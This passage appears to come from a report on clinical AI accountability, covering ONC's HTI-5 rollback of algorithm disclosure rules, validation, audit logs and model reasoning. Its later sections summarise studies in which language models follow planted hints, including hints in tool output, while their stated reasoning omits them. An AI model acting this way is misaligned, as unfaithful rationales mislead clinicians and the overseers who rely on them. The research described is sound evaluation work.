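ONC's proposed rule HTI-5, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, would drop the source attributes. ONC first cited developers' reports that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes. It added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on local data.

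ONC had predicted that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools, and that more sensitive sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later said it had found no evidence or published research to support these predictions.

Developers of certified software also complained that other technology companies could sell similar AI without meeting the same requirements. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat all such products alike. It also accepted the developers' view that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation.

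HTI-1 had cited two executive orders by President Biden on equity and AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order required agencies to review actions taken under the revoked AI order. ONC noted that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden's AI order, but said that many of its assumptions and objectives had matched the order's goals.

The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, whereas the proposal would have removed 34. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the requirements for source attributes and for risk management of predictive tools both end on 28 December 2026, and three of the rule's numbered amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.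 The department estimates that the rule as a whole will save $1.55 billion, a figure also reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. The Minnesota Department of Health compared the attributes to a nutrition label and warned that providers might be unable to judge a model's safety and bias in their own setting without facts such as the demographics of the training data. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which represents long-term care, asked for model cards and audit trails. Some commenters argued that the main readers of the attributes were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams.

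ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic objects that many decision support tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them.

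The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes. Its April 2025 letter was also the source ONC cited for the claim that clinicians lacked time to use the attributes. The claim is plausible, but it came from the companies that bore the cost of the requirement.

### Who reads the disclosures

The main criticism of disclosure is that it has no effect if nobody reads the documents. This criticism is convincing in the case of the treating clinician. A clinician who needs the right dose of apixaban will find it on the drug's label, not in thirty-one facts about how a company built its assistant.

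ONC's evidence is much weaker when applied to purchasers. Record systems with the attributes came into use at the start of 2025, and ONC published its proposal before the end of that year, so it was judging a ten-year forecast after less than twelve months. If nobody had to count how often the attributes were opened, one would also expect no public record of it, and hospital committees rarely publish their reasons for buying or rejecting a product. A single committee member might read the attributes once and make a decision that affects thousands of patients.

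The requirement could also have worked even if nobody read the disclosures, by prompting developers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped. HTI-5's supporters could reply that a developer might equally fill in the form with old or flattering results.

The evidence on the other side is thin too. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance, makes the source attributes a required item when a hospital takes in a new clinical AI tool. It also says the requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format. This supports the claim that purchasers were meant to read the attributes, but a checklist item doesn't show that any committee has rejected a tool because of what it read.

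After the patient's stroke, an investigator could also use disclosures to check whether the developer had warned hospitals against using the assistant for anticoagulants, or had promised monitoring that never took place. The investigator would still need an audit log to find out what the assistant recommended.

Records from Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment, illustrate the difference. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review. Out of every 100 requests, reviewers approved about 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. No document written before the launch could have included that result. But disclosure could have revealed that the vendors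 earned part of their pay from savings on denials, which gave the reviewers a reason to look closely.

A hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to do so at purchase and at every model update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may lose more from the change. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) had supported HTI-1 partly because it improved the transparency of algorithms.

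The criticism therefore refutes the claim that disclosure protects patients at the bedside, but not the claim that it helps hospitals choose which system to buy. Even a diligent hospital would be relying on the developer's own account of its product. If the hypothetical vendor with the 96% accuracy figure disclosed all its results by age, the hospital would still have to trust that the tests were sound or repeat them.

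### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Counting how often people open the attributes would be a start if the count separated ward staff from pharmacists, safety officers and purchasing teams. It would miss anyone who read them in a file the vendor emailed. Purchasing records would be more informative. Researchers could ask hospitals how many tools they rejected, restricted or tested locally because of something in the attributes or because an attribute was blank. ONC itself looked for two of these outcomes, the removal of poor algorithms and testing on local data.

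With the requirement gone from 28 December 2026, some hospitals will demand the attributes by contract and others won't. Researchers could then compare how many unsuitable tools each group buys and how quickly it withdraws them. But the hospitals that demand the attributes will probably also have more staff to check AI in other ways, so a difference between the groups might have little to do with disclosure.

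A randomised experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could ask hospital committees to choose between two dosing assistants with similar overall accuracy, one of which often fails patients over 80, and give the attributes to a random half of them. If half of the committees would pick the safer assistant without the attributes and three-quarters with them, about 58 committees in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment should include language models as well as conventional risk scores, since a committee working from a list of the tests a developer chose to run may find it much harder to judge a system that answers any question.

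## The view that tested performance and complete records matter most

A developer's disclosures are only as reliable as the tests behind them, so some philosophers, doctors and computer scientists care more about evidence of what the system does than about what the developer reveals or whether anyone can follow or explain the model. Part of that evidence comes from validation, which means measuring a system's output against known right answers or patient outcomes. The rest comes from records that let an outsider check what the system did in a particular case. The arguments for validation and for records come mostly from different people, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

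### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher London, who warned of a "lethal prejudice" against black boxes, compared medicine with engineering to argue for validation. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved, but doctors rarely know that much. For half a century they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, though how it works remains uncertain.

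London adds that plausible medical theories have often been wrong and have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Doctors' judgment can be opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts for age or other illnesses in ways colleagues often can't inspect. London concludes that careful testing should take priority over explanation.

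The apixaban label fits this argument. Its dosing rule follows the design of the drug's main trial, in which patients with at least two of the three characteristics received the lower dose. Clinicians use the rule because the trial succeeded, and no theory of clotting explains why the weight threshold should be 60 kg rather than 58 kg.

London defends relying on tested performance, even though the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective was both accurate and dangerous. In London's account, the model accurately predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it for another task, such as deciding who needs that care. London would therefore limit each system to the tasks for which someone has validated it.

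That limit would be very restrictive for language models. A drug's composition stays the same, and a trial tests it for a named condition. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, its advice depends on the system prompt, and the vendor may replace it within months. Under London's rule, a hospital could use an assistant for apixaban dosing once someone had tested it for that purpose, but the hospital would have to block most other questions clinicians ask.

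The comparison with drugs also depends on somebody running the trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covers every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. It links only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and three to studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Ashoo (2026), in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, points out that most of the testing measured diagnostic accuracy instead. The count leaves out clinical software that never went through FDA review.

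### Reliability in place of transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency can't provide the trust people expect from it. Suppose a second program, P, explains a black box, A. P's output gives a clinician a reason to trust A only if P describes A correctly. But the clinician can't follow P's workings either, so they also need a reason to trust P. A third program to explain P would raise the same problem.

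Durán and Jongsma conclude that trust has to come from evidence outside the algorithm. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a person can justifiably believe an output if the process behind it is reliable. They look for four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, such as a comparison of the assistant's doses with the label
- robustness analysis, which checks that a result doesn't depend on incidental features of the model
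- the system's history of success and failure in use
- expert knowledge, which might reveal that the test left out patients who meet only one criterion

The argument about P does not apply to the interpretable models that Rudin recommends, because a clinician can add up the label's points without a second program. Experiments can also end the chain of explanations. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the answer changed. This gave them evidence for their graph without another program to explain the graph. Durán and Jongsma could accept this evidence because it comes from a successful test.

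They also reject audits as a solution, but they use "audit" to mean surveying the code and how it functions. An auditor can check a dose by comparing the model's answers with the drug label, though nobody could check it by reading billions of weights.

Even a reliable output doesn't settle what the doctor should do, and Durán and Jongsma call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying a physician's action. An assistant might reliably state the labelled dose of apixaban for a patient who, after an earlier bleed, doesn't want any anticoagulant. The clinician can't use a reliability figure to weigh that patient's wishes against the risk of stroke. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms, starting with this gap between justified belief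 and justified action. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* lists, among their critics' common worries, whether reliabilism can replace transparency and whether it is enough for trust.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) puts a similar idea into terms a hospital could use. It contrasts intrinsic trust, which rests on interpretability, with extrinsic trust, which rests on validation, and proposes that an AI system should come with three promises to its users: one about reliability, one about scope and equity, and one about shift and uncertainty. For a dosing assistant, the promise about scope might name the age groups included in its testing. The promise about shift might commit the vendor to warn the hospital when its patients no longer resemble those in the test.

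### Explanations that reassure without informing

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a network, but it doesn't show what the network detected there. Clinicians tend to assume it detected what a doctor would have noticed. The explanation may also be wrong, so they have two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation in varied groups of patients. They consider explanations more useful to developers and auditors, who can look for faults across a whole system.

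Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2021, which HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises. Like Rudin, they criticise explanations in which a simpler function approximates a black box's outputs. Users learn little about the black box's logic but feel that they understand it better, which the group calls "ersatz understanding". The explanations may also be unstable, so changing a few pixels in an image can produce a contradictory one.

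The group also doubts that explanations make anyone more accountable. A product may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together partial explanations of them. A dosing assistant, for example, could use one program to search for documents, a language model to write the answer and another program to filter it.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions in which a fair procedure is especially important. If a hospital has more patients with kidney failure than dialysis machines, for example, they think it should use an interpretable model from the outset to allocate the machines, even if that model is less accurate.

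These criticisms are convincing when someone offers an explanation as a way to understand the model, but weaker when a clinician uses a written rationale as a list of things to check, such as the creatinine in the apixaban case. A validation report would not have shown the clinician what to look up.

### What an average says about one patient

A validation study measures how often a system is right for a group, while the clinician needs to know whether it is right for one patient. In an invented test of 1,000 patients, 200 should get the reduced dose of apixaban and the assistant gets 190 of them right. The other 800 should get the full dose, and it gets 760 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 95%. Suppose also that all 40 patients who wrongly get the reduced dose come from a group of 100 who meet only the age criterion. The error rate then depends heavily on which patients one counts:

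| Patients | Wrong doses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Those for whom the assistant recommends 2.5 mg | 40 of 230 | 17% |
| Those who meet only the age criterion | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Those who meet only the age criterion and for whom it recommends 2.5 mg | 40 of 40 | 100% |

The 82-year-old in the apixaban case belongs to all four groups. A clinician who knew only the overall accuracy would put the chance of a wrong dose at 5%, but checking the patient's weight and creatinine against the label would show that the dose was wrong.

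In laboratory medicine, for example, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes models that detect when a tube contains another patient's blood. Such mix-ups are rare, so a model with high overall accuracy can still give mostly false alarms. When researchers simulated a low rate of mix-ups, between 1% and 67% of alarms were correct for one version of the blood count, depending on the threshold they chose.

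Defenders of validation can reply that all medical evidence has this limitation. The trials of apixaban also reported averages, and doctors use them to treat individual patients. Researchers can partly address this by reporting results for smaller groups, but the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no fact considered. The label's three criteria divide patients into eight groups. Ten more facts, such as a recent fall or an interacting drug, would make 8,192 groups, and testing 100 patients in each would require 819,200 people. Testers therefore have to concentrate on the groups in which they suspect problems, and somebody still has to check the individual patient.

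### Why a validated system may be impossible to audit

Suppose independent researchers test the assistant on 10,000 patients and find that it recommends the labelled dose for 99% of them. After the patient's stroke, an investigator who has this study but no record of the conversation can only say that a wrong recommendation was unlikely. With a complete record, the investigator could establish that the recommendation was wrong, even if nobody had validated the assistant.

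In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, examine how an outsider can verify that an organisation followed its own rules when a computer made the decision. They argue that publishing the source code, which many people would suggest, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Disclosing a program's code is not enough, because the published program may not be the one that ran, and experts often can't tell from the code how it will behave on every input. Randomness makes the problem worse, because someone running a lottery could publish a fair program, run it until a friend won, and announce only the last result.

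Disclosure is not necessary because cryptography can prove some facts about information that stays secret. Before a decision, the organisation publishes a commitment:

c = H(r, x)

Here x is the rule or record, r is a long random number, and H is a function that turns any text into a short digital fingerprint. Nobody can work out x from c, or feasibly find a different x that gives the same c. The organisation can later show r and x to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint. If it matches c, the organisation has not changed x. With a zero-knowledge proof, the organisation can also prove that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing it.

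A hospital could use commitments to protect its logs. If it sent an outside body a fingerprint of each day's log, it could not secretly alter the apixaban entry after the stroke, but the fingerprint would not show whether the original log was complete. A zero-knowledge proof would help less. It could show that the vendor had run the promised model, but not that 2.5 mg was the wrong dose.

The organisation also has to publish the commitment before anyone disputes the decision. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to plan for oversight when they build a system. Designers should plan the system's logs at that stage too.

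### What the log has to contain

Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, argues that hospitals should build controls that people can review and audit into each clinical AI service. For generative AI, these include traceable sources, version management and human verification. An investigator of a single recommendation needs at least six entries in the log:

| Entry | What the investigator can't establish without it in the apixaban case |
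|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the system prompt, chart data and earlier messages | Whether the model received the right weight and creatinine, and whether an instruction told it to lower doses for older patients |
| Text of the retrieved documents | Whether the model had the current label, an old revision or only an article about frail patients |
| Exact model version | Which model gave the advice, and which other patients received advice from it |
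| Sampling settings, including the temperature and any random seed | Under what conditions to repeat the question to find out whether 2.5 mg was the usual answer |
| Complete output, as the clinician saw it | Whether the assistant recommended 2.5 mg at all, and what reasons or warnings came with it |
| Clinician's action | Whether the clinician accepted the advice, changed it or had already chosen the dose |

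An investigator who saw only the clinician's typed question, and not the full prompt, might blame the wrong part of the system. Suppose the software had taken a weight of 58 kg from an old visit. The prompt would have described a patient who met two criteria, and 2.5 mg would have been the right dose for that patient. Replacing the model would not fix the error, because the fault lay in the connection to the chart.

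The log should keep the retrieved passages themselves, since a link may lead to a newer version of the document by the time anyone investigates. Sugihara and colleagues warn that retrieval from an outdated or inaccurate database can lead a model to assign the wrong medical codes. An old drug label could likewise cause it to state the wrong dose.

Hospitals can also learn from clinicians' actions in aggregate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals monitor how often people override a system, how well it performs in different patient groups, and how closely its stated probabilities match actual results (its calibration). A falling override rate may mean that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. The hospital can tell which only by reviewing a sample of the accepted advice for errors.

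A hospital may not know the exact model version or any instructions the vendor adds. If it wants the vendor to log more than the law requires, it has to ask for this in its contract.

### Why asking again may give a different answer

Even with all six entries, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the recommendation. If the assistant recommends 2.5 mg 73% of the time, as in the earlier example, an investigator who submits the same prompt once has a 27% chance of getting the correct dose instead, and may then wrongly suspect that the log is false.

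Repeating the original draw exactly requires the same random numbers. Programs usually generate these from a starting number called a seed, which the vendor may not have kept. Even with the same seed, the result may change because of the rounding differences that Yeh and colleagues blamed for varying answers at a temperature of zero.

The investigator can instead repeat the question many times. In 20 attempts, the assistant would recommend 2.5 mg about 15 times, which would show that the wrong dose was its usual answer.

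Rerunning the question works only if the system has not changed. A vendor may change the weights, the hidden instructions or the search software without changing the product's name. Suppose an unannounced update cuts the chance of the wrong dose from 73% to 10%. The investigator would see the wrong dose about twice in 20 attempts and might conclude that the original patient had been unlucky. The hospital might then never look for other patients who asked similar questions before the update and were told the wrong dose.

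A log with the exact version would reveal that the model had changed, but the investigator could repeat the test only if someone still had the old version. A hospital that uses a closed model can't keep a copy, so it depends on the vendor to preserve old versions. The hospital can still look for unannounced updates by sending the assistant the same invented patient cases every week and checking whether its error rate changes. Validation results also depend on the version, because results from before an update describe the earlier product.

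### Oversight after a system goes live

A tool's performance can change even if its vendor doesn't modify it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives several causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems. So someone has to keep testing the tool and reading the logs.

It is unclear how often hospitals do this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live.

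The finding does not support such a strong conclusion. A study may not mention monitoring because it ended at launch or focused on something else. Yesil gives neither the review's title nor its authors, so readers can't easily check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Twelve studies also can't establish how common monitoring is across hospitals.

Two broader reviews are more cautious. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found limited direct evidence about monitoring in live use, all from a few studies, mostly in radiology and in high-income countries. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, concluded that oversight after deployment exists, but that hospitals carry it out unevenly and guidance leaves parts of it unspecified. Guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and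 Quality (AHRQ) similarly notes that some hospitals already have teams to govern clinical AI while others are just starting to explore the tools.

Unclear responsibility may be part of the reason. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) states that organisations don't always settle who must monitor and correct a clinical AI system, and examines cases including IBM's Watson for Oncology and a sepsis model from the record vendor Epic. With a dosing assistant, the vendor and the hospital might each assume that the other reviews wrong doses.

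At Saint-Luc in Brussels, clinicians did much of their checking of the assistant before launch. Griot and colleagues report that physicians from several specialties were involved from choosing the first uses through testing the interface. They also attended a one-hour pre-launch session to look for limitations. The ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, so the hospital could introduce the assistant without a formal trial protocol.

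Users' feedback fell after the pilot, but a hospital with complete logs can review conversations that nobody has complained about. A random 2% of Saint-Luc's 14,910 conversations would be about 298. At five minutes each, a clinician could read them in roughly 25 hours over five months. If 1% of conversations contained a serious error, the sample would include about three. Three would be enough to alert the hospital to a problem, but too few to show which drugs or patients it affected.

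## Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

A hospital reviewer who finds a wrong dose in a sampled conversation will want to know what caused it. The model's rationale helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. A rationale can seem plausible to the reader without being faithful, a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out for natural language processing systems.

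Suppose the clinician in the apixaban case had typed "I was planning to give 2.5 mg", and this remark led the model to choose the lower dose. The rationale about age and kidney function would be plausible but unfaithful, and the clinician would mistake their own guess, repeated by the model, for a second opinion. If the model had instead applied a crude rule about age and written "the patient is over 80, and everyone over 80 takes the lower dose", the rationale would be faithful but not plausible to a pharmacist, who would spot the error immediately.

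Whether a model's stated reasons are medically right is a separate question from whether they produced its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

Some writers also call an answer "faithful" if it sticks to the documents supplied, and a vendor may mean this when it advertises a faithful assistant. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, replaced the treatments in clinical trial reports with invented words or toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, so their answers were faithful to the documents but unsafe.

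### How researchers test a rationale

Researchers usually can't observe what produced an answer, so they change something and see how the answer and the reasons respond. The commonest test plants a cue:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that should make no difference, such as the clinician's guess.
3. Pick out the answers that changed because of the cue.
4. Count how many of their rationales mention it.

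cue-admission rate = (answers that changed because of the cue and mention it) / (all answers that changed because of the cue)

Suppose researchers send 200 dosing questions with and without the remark "I was planning to give 2.5 mg". The remark changes 50 answers, and 12 of those 50 rationales mention it, a rate of 24%. Another 60 rationales mention the remark although it did not change the answer, perhaps to explain that the drug label doesn't support that dose. Counting every mention would give 72/200, or 36%, and make the model look more candid than it was. Researchers should also send the plain questions twice. If 5 of the 200 answers switch to 2.5 mg without the remark, about 5 of the 50 changes were probably due to chance.

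*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* responds to this kind of test by arguing in its subtitle that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The rationale might omit the hint and still report other steps accurately, but a reviewer investigating why the dose was wrong needs to know what changed it.

In another test, researchers cut the chain of thought short, delete a step or reverse a key word, then have the model continue from there. In the apixaban case, they might change "below" to "above" in "creatinine is below the threshold". If the dose changes, the chain contributed to the answer. If the dose stays the same, the model may not have needed the chain, or it may have worked the answer out again from the question, which is still in its input.

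Researchers can also run a counterfactual test and compare the new rationale as well as the new dose. If the model correctly recommends 5 mg for the 82-year-old and they then raise the creatinine to 1.6, so that 2.5 mg becomes correct, there are four possible results:

| New dose | New rationale | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | Counts creatinine as a second criterion | The reasons and the dose respond together, as they should if the reasons are faithful |
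| 2.5 mg | Still counts one criterion | The creatinine affected the dose in a way the rationale leaves out |
| 5 mg | Counts creatinine as a second criterion | The stated reasons did not determine the dose |
| 5 mg | Still counts one criterion | Neither the reasons nor the dose responded |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes explaining an answer faithfully from naming a realistic change that would call for a different answer. A model might faithfully explain the current dose but fail to state that a creatinine of 1.5 would change it.

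All these tests measure only a model's outward behaviour. The review in *A rubric landscape* found no clinical work that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity, so the few medical examples that Anthropic's researchers traced remain isolated cases.

### What planted cues revealed in general-purpose tests

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. When the researchers biased the models toward wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

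Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are obsolete, and this weakness may have faded. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on medical exam questions, with the correct option always in position B in the examples. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of their explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had hardly influenced their answers.

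Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write a long chain of thought before answering. It gave the models six kinds of hint and measured how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint the model had used. The rate was often below 20%. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the rate at first, but the gains soon levelled off, as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) also reports.

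*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest cue test for models released in 2026. The test covered 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with questions on topics such as politics and ethics. Each cue either stated the user's preference or let the model infer it from sources such as emails and notes. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool.

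Under a stricter standard, a chain counted as candid only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; a mention alone was not enough. In all 15 models, chains met this standard less often when the cue came through a tool than through a message, and less often when it was implicit than when it was explicit. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

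The study also measures how often an answer follows the cue silently:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision to do so, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without recording that decision. The actual levels are uncertain because a second AI judge scored every model higher for candour than the first did, but the second judge's scores reproduced the main comparisons.

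The questions were not medical, but the result about tools matters for clinical products, which take chart notes and journal articles from other software. If the pattern holds in medicine, a line in an old note about "apixaban 2.5 mg" could influence the dose the model recommends, and the model could be less likely to mention that line in its reasoning than if the clinician had typed the same words.

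### Wrong hints on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one version of the test, the hint was always wrong.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Answers that changed to the hinted option | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
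| ChatGPT-5 | 65 points | 72% | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69 points | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 points | 82% | Almost none |

The last column counts mentions of the hint in all the answers to questions with a wrong hint, while the cue-admission rate covers only the answers that the hint changed. For Claude, we can calculate only a range for that rate. The hint changed 77 of the 100 answers, and 51 of the 100 explanations mentioned it. If all 51 mentions were in explanations of changed answers, the rate would be 51/77, or 66%. If the explanations of all 23 unchanged answers mentioned the hint, the other 28 mentions would be for changed answers, and the rate would be 28/77, or 36%.

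The fall in accuracy probably exaggerates the danger in practice, because developers train these models to follow instructions and a line that claims to give the correct answer is close to an instruction. It is more troubling that two of the models did not mention the hint, although the researchers searched for set phrases and may have missed subtle acknowledgements. Claude acknowledged the hint more often but followed it about as often as the others. An acknowledgement protects a patient only if the clinician reads it and sees that the hint was wrong.

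### Removing the facts a model cites

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question supporting each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 MedQA questions. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and cited five concepts to support it. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features or the mother's history did not. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score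 of 60%. The average across all six models was 23.3%.

These low figures don't prove that the other reasons were false, because when one fact is removed, the remaining facts may still support the answer. For example, a model might correctly recommend the reduced dose of apixaban for a patient who meets all three of the label's criteria, citing age, weight and creatinine. Removing any one of these wouldn't change the dose, because the other two still justify 2.5 mg. The rationale would score zero out of three even though it is completely faithful. Exam questions often contain several findings that support the same diagnosis, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasons.

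Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then supply clinical language to match. But the same pattern could arise because easy questions contain more clues than the model needs and unstable answers change whatever the researchers remove. Consistent with this explanation, cited concepts mattered less often for questions that a model answered more consistently. Removing irrelevant sentences for comparison would show how many changes were due to chance.

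Afolabi and colleagues also report that the removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the models had initially answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, and their overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals, so this is weak evidence that the stated reasons did not affect the answers.

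### Damaging the chain of thought

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it combines three kinds of test. The researchers studied 14 models on four sets of medical questions and could read the reasoning chains of the 11 open-weight models.

They first altered clinical details in the questions, such as the patient's age or sex, whether the patient had a fever, or how severe a disease was. In one case, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute illness in its chain of thought and again recommended acetazolamide. Across the open-weight models, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

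Keeping the original answer was usually not a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The problem was the written reasoning, which mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. Reasoning can take account of a detail without repeating the word, but when an AI judge assessed the meaning instead, the share of cases in which neither the answer nor the reasoning responded to the detail was about the same, at 74.3%.

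Xu and colleagues next damaged the chains by deleting, reordering or replacing parts of them. The typical change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. They also asked nine of the open-weight models to answer without a chain, and the median model did slightly better that way. If a chain adds nothing to accuracy, it probably isn't what produces the correct answers.

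They call such chains "decorative", meaning that the text did not cause the answer. They stop short of calling them unfaithful, which would require that the text also misdescribe the real cause. They accept that a decorative chain can still help a reader check the answer.

Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none was a leading model of late 2026. All the questions had fixed options. A model that writes a treatment plan from a long chart may depend much more on its intermediate text.

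### Whether unfaithful reasons are at least correct

Even an unfaithful rationale may lead the treating clinician to the fact that exposes an error, as the remark about kidney function did in the apixaban case. This works best when the individual statements in the rationale are true, and a model that gives better answers doesn't necessarily give more accurate statements in its rationales.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the worked solutions of a larger one. Its accuracy on MedQA, measured by a vote among 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of reasoning steps that an AI judge flagged as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and the share they marked as wrong rose less, from about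 23% to 36%.

Even when both versions of the model chose the correct answer, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after retraining. In one such case, the retrained model confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. A hospital that tested only final answers would have preferred the version with the worse explanations. Larger models trained the same way showed smaller increases.

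The reasoning behind wrong answers can be informative. Liu, Liu and Wright, in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026, examined the 63 MedQA questions out of 1,273 that OpenAI's o1 got wrong. They set aside 26 because the questions themselves were faulty. They sorted the other 37 by the main error in the written reasoning:

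- 11 gave too much weight to minor findings and too little to important ones
- 11 involved treatment, such as misapplied guidelines
- 9 involved diagnosis
- 6 involved ethics or statistics

In one case, the model's reasoning emphasised a patient's asbestos exposure and neglected a long smoking history, weight loss and anaemia, which were stronger evidence of lung cancer. A doctor could notice that imbalance by reading the text, regardless of what had produced the answer.

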